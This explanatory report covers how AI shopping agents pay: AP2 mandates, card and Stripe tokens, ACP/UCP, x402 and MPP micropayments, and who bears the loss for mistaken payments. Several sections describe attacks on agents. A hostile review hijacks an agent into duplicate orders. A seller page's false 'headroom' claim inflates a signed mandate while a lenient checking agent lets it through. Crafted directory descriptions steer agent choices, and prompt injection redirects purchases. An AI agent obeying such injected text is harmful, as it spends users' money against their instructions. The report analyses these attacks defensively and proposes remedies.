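The $58 order is the dangerous one because it has a permitted shop, a permitted price and valid signatures, but the cartridges don't fit the printer. To exclude it, the mandate has to list the product numbers and quantity the agent may buy. The quantity has to match exactly, so the agent couldn't add a ream of paper either. If a mandate is too vague, the shop can return an error and ask for the manager to approve the final order.

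The shop and the wallet company check different conditions. The wallet company refuses the $64 order because the payment mandate contains the limit. Only the shop checks the items, and it has a reason to be careless, since it would lose a sale by refusing the $58 order. If the shop lets that order through, the wallet company can't notice the mistake from the payment mandate alone. The office would have the wrong ink, but it would also have good evidence against the shop, because the shop signed the contents of the basket.

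AP2 also lets the agent hide details that a shop doesn't need. For example, the usual ink shop can see that it is on the manager's list, but not which competitor is also on it.

The manager could approve a year of orders at once. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a mandate for monthly payments with a maximum number of uses and a total budget. A budget of $650 would cover twelve orders at $54, but if the agent spent $60 every month, the eleventh order would fail. Someone has to keep a running total to enforce the budget. However, AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires, so approving a new one each month would be safer and wouldn't take the manager long.

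The same page defines the limit on an order as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company's software works in cents and another's in dollars, a limit of 6000 could mean $60 in the first and $6,000 in the second.

### Whose signature counts as the manager's

AP2 accepts two kinds of approval for a mandate "signed by the user." In one, the manager's wallet signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as the company that issued the card. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the manager a confirmation screen and then signs with its own key, so the mandate does not carry the manager's signature.

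In the second case the signature is evidence that the company says it has the manager's consent. That may be enough when the company is reliable and keeps its key where the agent can't access it, as AP2 requires. But each shop and wallet company has to decide which agent companies to believe, so small developers have the same disadvantage as with signed web requests.

### Who can stop the agent from spending twice

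The $60 limit applies to each order, so it caps the office's loss at $60 only if the agent can't use the mandate again. Unless an open mandate allows repeated orders, AP2's specification forbids the agent to present it again until the agent has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. It is strange to rely on the agent to follow this rule, because the agent is a potential attacker. The security page assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the language model. That may be a drafting error, because the same page requires developers to protect the receipts from the model.

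Suppose a review on one of the two permitted shops' sites hijacks the agent, which then places a $54 order at each shop. Both shops receive valid mandates for their own baskets, and neither learns of the other order. The office pays $108. With five shops on the list, the agent could spend up to $300.

The agent's harness could prevent this. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that the model request a signature through a tool, so that ordinary code can check each closed mandate before using the agent's key. A well-built harness would refuse the second order even if the model had been hijacked. But the shops and the wallet company can't tell from a signature whether the agent's developer built such a check.

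The wallet company can more easily enforce the rule, because it receives a payment mandate every time the agent asks for a token. It could record which open mandates the agent has already used, then either refuse to issue another token or cancel the first before issuing a second. Canceling the first token is useful if the first shop's website crashed and never sent a receipt, since a refusal would leave the office without ink until the manager signed a new mandate. AP2 allows credential providers, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates, but does not require them to.

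Even a careful wallet company can miss the second order if the agent gets its second token from a different wallet. The manager can prevent this by naming a single card in the mandate. An office choosing a wallet should also ask whether it rejects repeated use, because an AP2 label doesn't guarantee this.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated use among 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. It scores each threat by averaging two ratings out of ten, one for its severity as an ordinary security flaw and one for how much features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, make it worse. It then reduces the average by 3 percent because the attacks were demonstrations, not cases from real use. Repeated use scored 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 when several agents could use the same mandate at once. Both scores are just below 7.0, the start of the "high" category,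 which eight other threats reached.

### What a valid mandate cannot show

One of those eight, with a score of 7.2, is the manipulation of an agent before anyone signs anything. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated it with a camera. The user asks for one camera at no more than $50, and the attack goes like this:

1. The seller's product page falsely explains that a $50 purchase may need $80 of authorisation as "headroom". The seller's pricing tool also returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out who will receive the money.
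2. The agent copies the range into an open mandate, which now has an $80 limit and no restriction on who may be paid.
3. A second agent should compare the mandate with the user's request. A recent change to its instructions lets it accept differences that the context appears to justify, so it raises no objection.
4. The confirmation screen shows the $80 limit but describes it as headroom for a $50 camera, and the user approves.
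5. The seller charges $80, and every signature is valid.

The team built its own test system because it could find no complete public deployment of AP2. The demonstration also depends on a badly designed second agent. It shows that such an attack can work, but doesn't measure how often it would succeed against a real wallet. The remedies are fairly simple. Ordinary code should compare the limit with the user's request, and the confirmation screen should state the exact maximum and warn the user when the mandate doesn't restrict who may be paid.

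Mistakes in the agent's memory can enter a mandate in the same way. If the agent still remembers the Model 200, it may draft a mandate that names the Model 200's cartridge, and a manager in a hurry may approve it. Naming the item would then make matters worse, because the shop would accept the wrong cartridge and reject the right one.

The merchant list can also be less precise than it looks. Aviv and colleagues point out that when a purchase goes through a marketplace, the mandate may identify the marketplace but not the seller. An office that approves a marketplace may therefore be approving any seller there, including one that sells counterfeit ink.

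A mandate also doesn't show that the agent chose well. If the right cartridges cost $54 at one permitted shop and $60 at the other, the agent could buy the expensive ones because of a hostile review or because it never checked the cheaper shop, and the order would still satisfy the manager's conditions. AP2's security page says that a hijacked agent may make poor choices and that the conditions only limit the damage. That limit is probably good enough for ink, since the office overpays by $6. A mandate to book a business trip for up to $3,000 would leave much more room for a bad choice, and a good choice is harder to define in advance.

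### Payment tokens from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

A payment token replaces a card or account number and works only within set limits. AP2 uses one at the end of its process, but an agent can also pay with a token without AP2.

Stripe, a payment company, offers Shared Payment Tokens, each of which lets one seller charge a customer's saved payment method up to a maximum amount before an expiry date. The seller never receives the card number. A thief who steals a $60 token made out to the ink shop can't use it at any other shop. Stripe enforces the limit, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent to respect it.

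Stripe's Link wallet for agents works with shops that have no special software. The agent asks to spend a certain amount, the manager approves the request in the Link app, and the agent receives card details that work once. A browser agent can type these into an ordinary checkout. The manager has to be available to approve each request, which is a small burden for a monthly order.

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both dating from April 2025, bring tokens for agents into the card networks. The cardholder registers a card with an agent and confirms their identity. The network then issues a token tied to that agent, so the bank can recognise when an agent is paying and apply the cardholder's limits. These programmes have a large advantage in reach because most shops already accept both networks' cards. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live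 agent transactions in July.

A token that limits only the shop, the amount and the date would not block the $58 order for Model 200 cartridges, but a checkout mandate that names the item would, provided the shop checks the order against it. The two work well together, since an office with only one would lack either the check on the item or a convenient way to pay.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol

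The agent has to build an order before it can pay. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, gives it a standard way to do this without clicking through a website. StateSet's developer guide, *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, describes requests for creating, changing and completing an order. The ink agent would send the product number and quantity, and could add the buyer's details and the delivery address. ACP can pass the shop a limited token, such as one of Stripe's, to pay for the order.

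The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched with Shopify and several large retailers in January 2026, has a similar scope. A shop publishes a list of what its software can do, and the agent's platform uses the features that both sides support.

AP2 mandates are one of these optional features. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), they take effect only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. When both do, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires the shop to sign its prices and items, and the platform to prove that the user authorised the order. An agent can therefore buy ink through UCP without an AP2 mandate, so an office that wants one has to check that its shop supports them.

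| Route | What it adds | What it lacks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed conditions that the shop and payment companies can check | A way to build an order, and the means of payment |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens | A payment limited to one seller, an amount and a date | A check that the item is the one the user wanted |
| Link wallet for agents | Approval of each purchase, and single-use card details for ordinary checkouts | A way to buy while the user is unavailable |
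| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay | Card tokens tied to a particular agent, which banks can recognise | Payments outside the network's own cards |
| ACP | Standard requests for building and completing an order | A mandate signed by the user |
| UCP | Standard requests for building and completing an order, with optional AP2 mandates | Proof of the user's consent when AP2 is off |

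ACP and UCP are the clearest competitors, because a shop needs only one of them to take an order from a given agent. A large shop may support both so that it doesn't lose customers. A small ink shop will probably support whichever its website provider offers. Visa and Mastercard compete for payments, but shops have accepted both companies' cards for decades. AP2 complements UCP and the tokens, and it could in principle work with other shopping protocols, because it leaves the details of building an order to them. It doesn't depend on cards either, since Google provides sample code for paying with stablecoins.

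PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported in October that Shopify, Stripe and Walmart had joined an effort to create another standard, for how personal agents deal with companies. Stripe already supports ACP, and Shopify helped launch UCP, so both companies seem to be avoiding reliance on one standard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a single standard to prevail, because none probably will. Some companies are instead trying to connect the systems, and McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes one such project.

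### AP2 and the FIDO Alliance

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April. At the same time, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system for recording what a user authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2, so the two systems are less likely to become rivals.

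AP2 is not yet a FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that its payments group will evaluate and develop further, so the final rules may differ from version 0.2. For example, the group could make the optional check against repeated use mandatory.

FIDO's work has a good chance of wide support because of who belongs to its groups. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, which works on how users give agents authority, and Amazon has a vice-chair there. The members don't all want the same outcome, since OpenAI helped create ACP and Amazon blocks other companies' agents from its shop. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, writes that the donation also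 helps Google keep its influence over agent payments.

In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, published by the World Economic Forum in September 2026, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling on the industry to establish such standards. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on its own draft framework for agents that pay by card. The framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to information about what the customer authorised, which overlaps with the purpose of AP2's mandates.

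Few people can use AP2 yet. In July, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, listed early pilots of AP2 but no verified use by an outside company in a live service. An office that wants to limit its ink agent today will probably have to use a payment token to enforce the $60 limit and have the manager check the cartridge number.

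## How software pays software for small purchases

Mandates and card tokens suit the monthly ink order, but an agent may also make much smaller purchases. Before it orders, the ink agent might pay $0.02 for one query to a service that tracks cartridge prices across many shops. Customers of such services usually have to open an account, choose a subscription and enter card details, which could take the manager longer than looking up the prices by hand.

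Cards work poorly for tiny payments even when the account exists. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard rate for online card payments in the United States as 2.9 percent plus $0.30. On a $54 ink order, the fee is $1.87, or about 3.5 percent. On a $0.02 query, it is just over $0.30, or about 15 times the price. Stripe's *Machine payments* sets a minimum of $0.50 for card payments by agents.

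A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's designers anticipated small payments and reserved code 402 for "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* attributes this to the fixed fees on card payments, while *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes it to the effort of deciding whether each article or page is worth a few cents. An agent can make hundreds of these decisions within a limit that its user sets once, so card fees are now the larger obstacle.

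### An x402 payment, step by step

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that puts the old status code to use. The Linux Foundation now governs the protocol through a group whose members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and AWS. Payers almost always use USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency, in this case the US dollar. USDC moves on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The payer needs a wallet, software that holds the secret key for signing payments.

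Under the current x402 specification, the price query would go like this:

1. The agent requests the prices as it would any other web page.
2. The server answers with status 402 and its terms: the amount, the type of token, the blockchain, the address of the seller's wallet and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation. It contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the times when it becomes valid and expires, and a random number that works only once. The agent repeats its request with this authorisation attached.
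4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for it. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the times and the recipient, and simulates the transfer.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The server sends the agent the prices and a receipt.

The agent needs no account with the seller. The facilitator never holds the money. It can't raise the amount or send the money elsewhere, because the signature covers both the amount and the recipient. In the specification's example, the authorisation expires after 65 seconds.

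The wallet's software can best stop a bad payment, by refusing to sign it. The server or the facilitator can also decline to process a signed payment. Once the transfer has settled, the office can't reverse it and depends on the seller for a refund. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the agent, so x402 by itself would let a hijacked agent empty its wallet two cents at a time. The signature doesn't cover what the agent is buying, so it can't prove that the two cents were for cartridge prices.

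### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a company with its own payments blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. It uses the same status code and a similar exchange. According to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*, a service can offer several ways to pay, including stablecoins and cards, and the agent's software picks one. An agent can also label a request with a key, so that repeating it after a lost connection doesn't trigger a second purchase, according to Apify's *How agents pay for things with Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*.

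MPP's other main addition is the session, which here means a running tab with a seller, not a run of the agent. Dune says the agent authorises a spending limit at the start, then makes many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. If the ink agent authorises $1 and makes 400 queries at a fifth of a cent each, the seller can collect the $0.80 in one transaction instead of 400. Stripe lets sellers charge fractions of a cent this way, as long as the total they collect is at least one cent.

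A session saves little when an agent needs only one price. The difference between the protocols is also narrowing, because x402 can now settle payments in batches, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. The x402 protocol now also has an "upto" option, where the agent approves a maximum and the seller charges for actual use.

### Wallets, budgets and directories in AgentCore Payments

A developer who uses either protocol still needs somewhere to keep the money and a way to limit spending. AWS's payment service provides both. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the service connects agents to stablecoin wallets from Coinbase or from Privy, which Stripe owns. The office could fund the wallet with an ordinary card and would then have to give the agent permission to spend from it. AWS stores the developer's wallet credentials where the agent can't read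 them.

Each payment session has a maximum amount and an expiry time. Before a payment is signed, the service compares it with the remaining budget. With a $1 budget, the ink agent could make 50 queries at 2 cents each, and the service would refuse the 51st. The limit also protects the office from an agent that keeps paying by mistake, such as through repeated retries. But the service checks only the amount and the time, so a hijacked agent could still waste the whole dollar. The developer also has to control how many sessions the agent can start, since each has its own budget.

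The service logs every payment, so developers can check for unusual spending afterward. It also gives agents a directory of paid services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, the guide to the trial version, reported more than 10,000 listings. For the finished product, AWS replaced the full list with services selected for quality and availability.

Coinbase's directory needed pruning. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 25,163 of its listings that accepted payment on Base, the blockchain Coinbase developed. The listings shared just 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. When the team contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, about half answered with a request for payment.

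### How much agents really spend

According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. But the number of payments is weak evidence of how much agents buy, because anyone with two wallets can write a program that sends money back and forth between them.

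Ling and colleagues tried to separate such traffic from real purchases. They collected data on 136.7 million payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, and traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went next.

| Type of payment | Share of payments (%) | Share of value (%) | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or money circulating in a closed group of wallets | 21.2 | 54.1 | 23.9 |
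| Other payments within a group of linked wallets | 63.8 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Payments to a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0 | 29.1 | 12.8 |

Only the payments in the top row are certainly artificial. Some of the linked wallets may belong to a platform that manages them for real customers, and a payment in the bottom row may have gone to a wallet that the payer secretly controls. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of that $12.8 million, about $670 a day, to services listed in Coinbase's directory. They put genuine spending between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

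Artificial payments are cheap to make because the facilitator usually covers the network fee, and they can raise a service's position in some public rankings, which sort by number of payments. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times. The largest sustained fall in the daily number of payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator started charging for each payment, although some large operators were also winding down that month.

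Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, used a different method for the analytics company TRM Labs and also arrived at a small number. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the value. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that half, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from AI agents. If a wallet always paid the same price, the tests classified it as an ordinary script, so they would miss an agent like the ink agent if it bought only 2-cent price queries.

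Much larger totals usually include other kinds of payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment on five blockchains in August that used the same kind of signature as x402. A single service for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the money. After Bitquery excluded two sets of wallets that kept paying each other, about 2.2 million small automated payments a month remained. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 that month, but more than nine in ten sellers with at least 100 payments in July were still selling in August.

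The Chainalysis report offers some evidence that use is becoming more regular. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and more wallets now receive repeat deposits. Developers with steady work for their agents would produce this pattern, but so would an operator who funds many wallets to inflate usage figures.

MPP has less of a record. Visa reports about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, with identified test activity removed.

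The genuine purchases are mostly of tools for developers. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists web scraping at $0.01 per query, browser sessions and image generation. Levine invests in cryptocurrency companies and bought the article's data through x402 for $0.47.

### Attacks on x402

A web server answers in a fraction of a second, while a blockchain transfer takes longer and can occasionally fail or be undone. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, exploited this gap and several others. They sent more than 25,000 payment requests on test networks and checked four live services.

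Most of the attacks let a buyer avoid paying. If a server delivers as soon as the facilitator has verified the signature, the transfer may still fail afterward, leaving the buyer with a free product. With an honest facilitator, this happened in up to 5.2 percent of requests. An attacker can also send the same signed payment many times. The blockchain accepts it only once, but a carelessly written server may deliver each time, and one live service delivered 248 times for a single payment. Ordinary web caches, which store copies of pages to save time, also leaked paid content to visitors who had not paid.

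Buyers can also lose money if an attacker obtains a signed payment and submits it to the blockchain before the facilitator does. The money leaves the buyer's wallet, the facilitator's attempt fails, and the server refuses to deliver. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) points out that x402's usual scheme uses a type of transfer that anyone holding the signed message can submit, even though the underlying standard recommends another type for such cases.

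The last attack begins before any payment, when the agent chooses a service. In a simulated directory, agents chose one server with a carefully written description up to 71.8 percent of the time. The office's agent would pay a fake price service only 2 cents a query, but the answers could send it to an overpriced shop for the $54 order.

Sellers can prevent most of these attacks without changing how agents pay. Li and colleagues recommend that a server wait for settlement, record each payment before delivering, tie it to one product, and tell caches not to store paid pages. They reported their findings to Coinbase. It is unclear how often criminals use these methods. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) searches about 120 million transactions for suspicious patterns but labels none as confirmed attacks.

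### Stablecoins, prepaid accounts and cards

A single 2-cent payment is clearly cheaper by stablecoin than by card. Bitquery estimates that the network fee on Base takes about a fifth of a typical small payment, which is roughly 0.12 cents. But a prepaid account can cost just as little. If the office deposits $10 by card, the $0.59 fee spread over 500 queries is also about 0.12 cents per query.

Stablecoins therefore help most when an agent buys a little from many sellers. To make one query at each of 20 services, the office would have to open 20 accounts and deposit $200 to spend 40 cents. With a stablecoin wallet, it could deposit a few dollars once.

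Card payments commonly take one to three business days to reach the seller, while x402 payments arrive in seconds. The faster payment mainly benefits the seller, because a card buyer doesn't have to wait for the money to arrive before receiving the product.

Accounts and cards are better when something goes wrong. A seller can identify a registered customer who misuses a service, but a wallet address doesn't reveal its owner. Hodge notes that public registries of agents rely on voluntary claims that nobody verifies. Stripe lets sellers refund machine payments if they agree to, but a card customer has other remedies if the seller refuses. Few people would pursue a refund of 2 cents, so refunds matter much more for the ink than for the price query.

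Sellers also already have customers and billing systems. The companies on Levine's list all accept cards, and x402 mainly lets a newcomer try their product once without a subscription. Visa, which has an interest in both systems, expects cards to be used for ordinary shopping and stablecoins for the smallest payments. An office could split its payments the same way, buying its ink with a card token and keeping no more than a few dollars in the agent's wallet.

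## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

The office can lose $54 on an ink order if the agent misreads the cartridge number, a hostile page redirects the purchase, or the shop describes the cartridges wrongly. Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the office authorised the payment, which is separate from whether it wanted the ink. The table gives the likely outcomes for an American office that pays by credit card.

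| What went wrong | Did the office authorise the payment? | Who could most easily have prevented it? | Who probably pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the number | Almost certainly | The company that provides the agent, or the manager by naming the item in a mandate | The office, unless the shop accepts a return |
| A hostile page redirected the purchase | Open to argument | The company that provides the agent | The office if the goods arrive as described, otherwise the seller or its bank |
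| The shop misdescribed the cartridges | Yes | The shop | The shop |

Liability for an agent's mistaken payments is not settled. Regulators have not yet applied the American definitions of an unauthorised payment to AI agents, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants.

### The agent misreads the cartridge number

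Suppose the manager asks for cartridge 62 and the agent orders cartridge 26. If the agent paid by debit card or bank transfer, the relevant American rule is Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers, to $50 if the customer reports a lost card quickly. But under the official commentary, a customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. The customer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software, so a customer who gives an agent login details has presumably authorised whatever it pays.

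Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which also has a $50 limit. It treats a payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others reasonably to believe that they gave permission. A shop that receives a valid card and a $54 order for ink has no reason to suspect that the manager wanted a different cartridge. Under both regulations, standing permission therefore makes it much harder for the user to show that a payment was unauthorised.

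The office also has less protection than a household. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or family use. Regulation Z's limit applies to business credit cards, but a company with ten or more cards can agree to different terms with its bank. The right to dispute a card bill because the goods were not as agreed covers only consumer credit.

An order that an agent places by mistake is probably still binding. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made by "electronic agents", if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the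 error. That would help a person who mistyped a number at a shop's checkout, but it does not clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that existing safeguards, such as logins and credit limits, stop many unwanted purchases. They would stop an agent from spending $50,000 on ink, but not from placing an ordinary $54 order for the wrong cartridge.

### Standing permission in the European Union

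The EU's Payment Services Directive also treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. That consent can cover a series of payments. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

For most online payments the bank must also carry out strong customer authentication. This requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. A manager can easily meet this requirement when approving a finished order, but not when giving standing permission to spend up to €60 at either of two shops, because the amount and payee haven't been decided yet.

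Some payments of up to €30 are exempt, as is a series of identical payments to one payee. The shop can also charge the card under an agreement that the customer authenticated earlier. If that agreement did not state the exact amount, and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund. Visa offers passkeys that link each agent payment to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction, and says these passkeys support compliance with the rules.

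If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer committed fraud. European banks therefore have a strong reason to require it. The rules cover payments with the wrong payer, payee or amount, but not purchases of the wrong product. Consumers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Businesses have no such right, and their banks can also ask them to waive some of the payment protections.

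### A hostile page redirects the purchase

If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal the card number and a thief then uses it, the payment is unauthorised in the usual sense, because the office never gave the thief permission. If the injection instead makes the agent pay the attacker's shop, the bank can argue that the office gave the agent the card and has to accept the result.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the customer initiates without authority. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called an agent a tool and not a person. The office could therefore reply that the attacker initiated the payment, using the hijacked agent as a tool. That argument may well fail, because the ruling concerned a different law. But the bank's comparison with a careless employee is also imperfect, since a program can't be an employee.

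Fraud rules have usually assumed that the criminal deceives a person. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that fraudsters may now need to fool only the AI, and asks who should bear the loss when they do. The payment method also affects how much the office can recover. If the attacker's shop takes a card payment and sends nothing, the office can dispute the charge as an undelivered order. A settled stablecoin transfer can't be reversed. If the attack only steered the agent to overpriced but genuine ink, the office will probably have to pay.

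### The shop misdescribes the product, and the office asks for a chargeback

If the shop's page wrongly states that a cartridge fits the Model 300, the office authorised the payment but did not get what the shop promised. In American commercial law, a seller's description of goods is a promise about them, and a buyer can reject goods that don't match it. The law applies to businesses as well as consumers. If the shop refuses a refund, the office can ask its bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the card network's rules:

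1. The manager explains the problem to the bank that issued the card. The bank chooses a reason code that fits the complaint and usually credits the office's account.
2. The claim goes through the card network to the shop's bank, which takes the money back from the shop and often adds a fee.
3. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence against the claim.

Visa's dispute code 10.4 covers fraud in online payments, and 13.3 covers goods that are not as described. Chargeflow explains that the code depends on what the customer claims, whatever part the agent played. Code 13.3 fits well when the shop misdescribed the cartridge. A 13.3 claim should fail if the agent misread the number, because the shop sent cartridge 26 as its page described it.

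If the manager instead claims fraud, the shop may struggle to dispute it. Shops usually rely on the buyer's network address, device and browsing history as evidence, but in an agent's order these may belong to the agent company. The shop normally bears the loss from an online fraud claim. If it used an authenticated payment token from a card network's agent programme, the bank that issued the card typically bears the loss.

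An agent can also make a misdescription harder to prove. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. The shop may have corrected its page by the time the ink arrives. A screenshot of the listing, saved by the harness before it pays, would be the office's best evidence.

### What signed mandates and receipts can prove

In a dispute, AP2 lets the parties combine the two mandates with their receipts. If the signatures, conditions and hashes all pass verification, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw.

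Who bears the loss for the wrong order of cartridge 26 depends largely on what the manager signed. If the manager approved only a $60 limit and two shops, the mandates prove that the order was within those limits, which helps the shop and the bank. They don't prove that the manager wanted cartridge 26, since the agent chose it. If the mandate named cartridge 62, the same records count against the shop for accepting the order. If the manager approved the exact basket, including cartridge 26, the office has little basis for a complaint unless the confirmation screen was misleading.

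The bank may not have the records it needs, because the payment mandate doesn't list the items. It might have to ask the agent or the shop for the basket, and either of them could be at fault. AP2's designers say automatic retrieval would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't include it.

The mandates also leave out the manager's original request. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* makes a similar criticism of Visa's rules, which preserve the instructions and the order confirmation but not the reasoning that connected them. An office should keep its own copy of each request, because the copy may be its only proof that it asked for cartridge 62.

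### What the companies' terms provide

Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent company does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. According to Chargeflow, the same rules require the agent to buy only within the cardholder's criteria but set no special dispute procedure. It is therefore unclear how a bank should weigh an agent's breach of those criteria against the cardholder's responsibility.

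In April, American Express announced more generous protection for eligible cardholders. It covers mistakes by registered agents if the cardholder approved the agent and the agent sent a signed record of the intended purchase. This could cover the misread number, but American Express did not say in the announcement whether it or the shop would bear the cost.

Agent companies mostly leave refunds to the seller. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November for some American subscribers, and under its terms OpenAI will not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. The user approves the shop, items, amount and delivery details of each purchase, and has to approve again if an important detail changes. These approvals make unexpected purchases less likely, but they also give the seller good evidence against a user who overlooked an error, such as a wrong cartridge number.

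Banks have done the most to protect themselves. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns customers that from 24 November the bank may treat an outside agent's requests as their own. Under the full terms, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), such requests are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". This includes requests based on manipulated inputs, which would cover prompt injection. The bank already had a similar rule for people. In May, its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for their delegates' transactions, "including those you did not want or intend".

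The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Citibank now also treats agents' transactions as approved by the customer, while JPMorgan Chase has blocked outside agents that log in with customers' passwords. The banks' terms can't remove the rights that Regulation E gives consumers, and Wells Fargo's apply only as far as the law allows. The terms matter much more for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover.

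### Regulators in 2026

California is examining whether bank terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, PYMNTS reported in October in *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's November guidance mainly covers agents that move money, borrow or invest, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Companies have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation.

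The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Chargeflow reports that consumers would choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet certain limits, such as a maximum price. An agent company that is paid to suggest a deal would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal does not allocate chargeback losses, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on it.

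### Who should pay

The case for making the user pay is that the user chose the agent, set its limits and benefits from its work. A manager who has to pay for a wrong cartridge has a reason to specify the right one and check the order. But a manager can't inspect a model or judge how well it resists prompt injection, and constant checking would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The agent company is better placed to find and fix such faults because it can study failures across many customers. It can also spread the cost. If one order in 200 went wrong and each mistake cost $54, covering every mistake would add 27 cents per order. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to be responsible for transaction accidents, and a New York enforcement attorney took a similar position in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).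 Developers can object that some losses come from vague requests and that fully covered users would become careless. An open-source agent may also have no company behind it.

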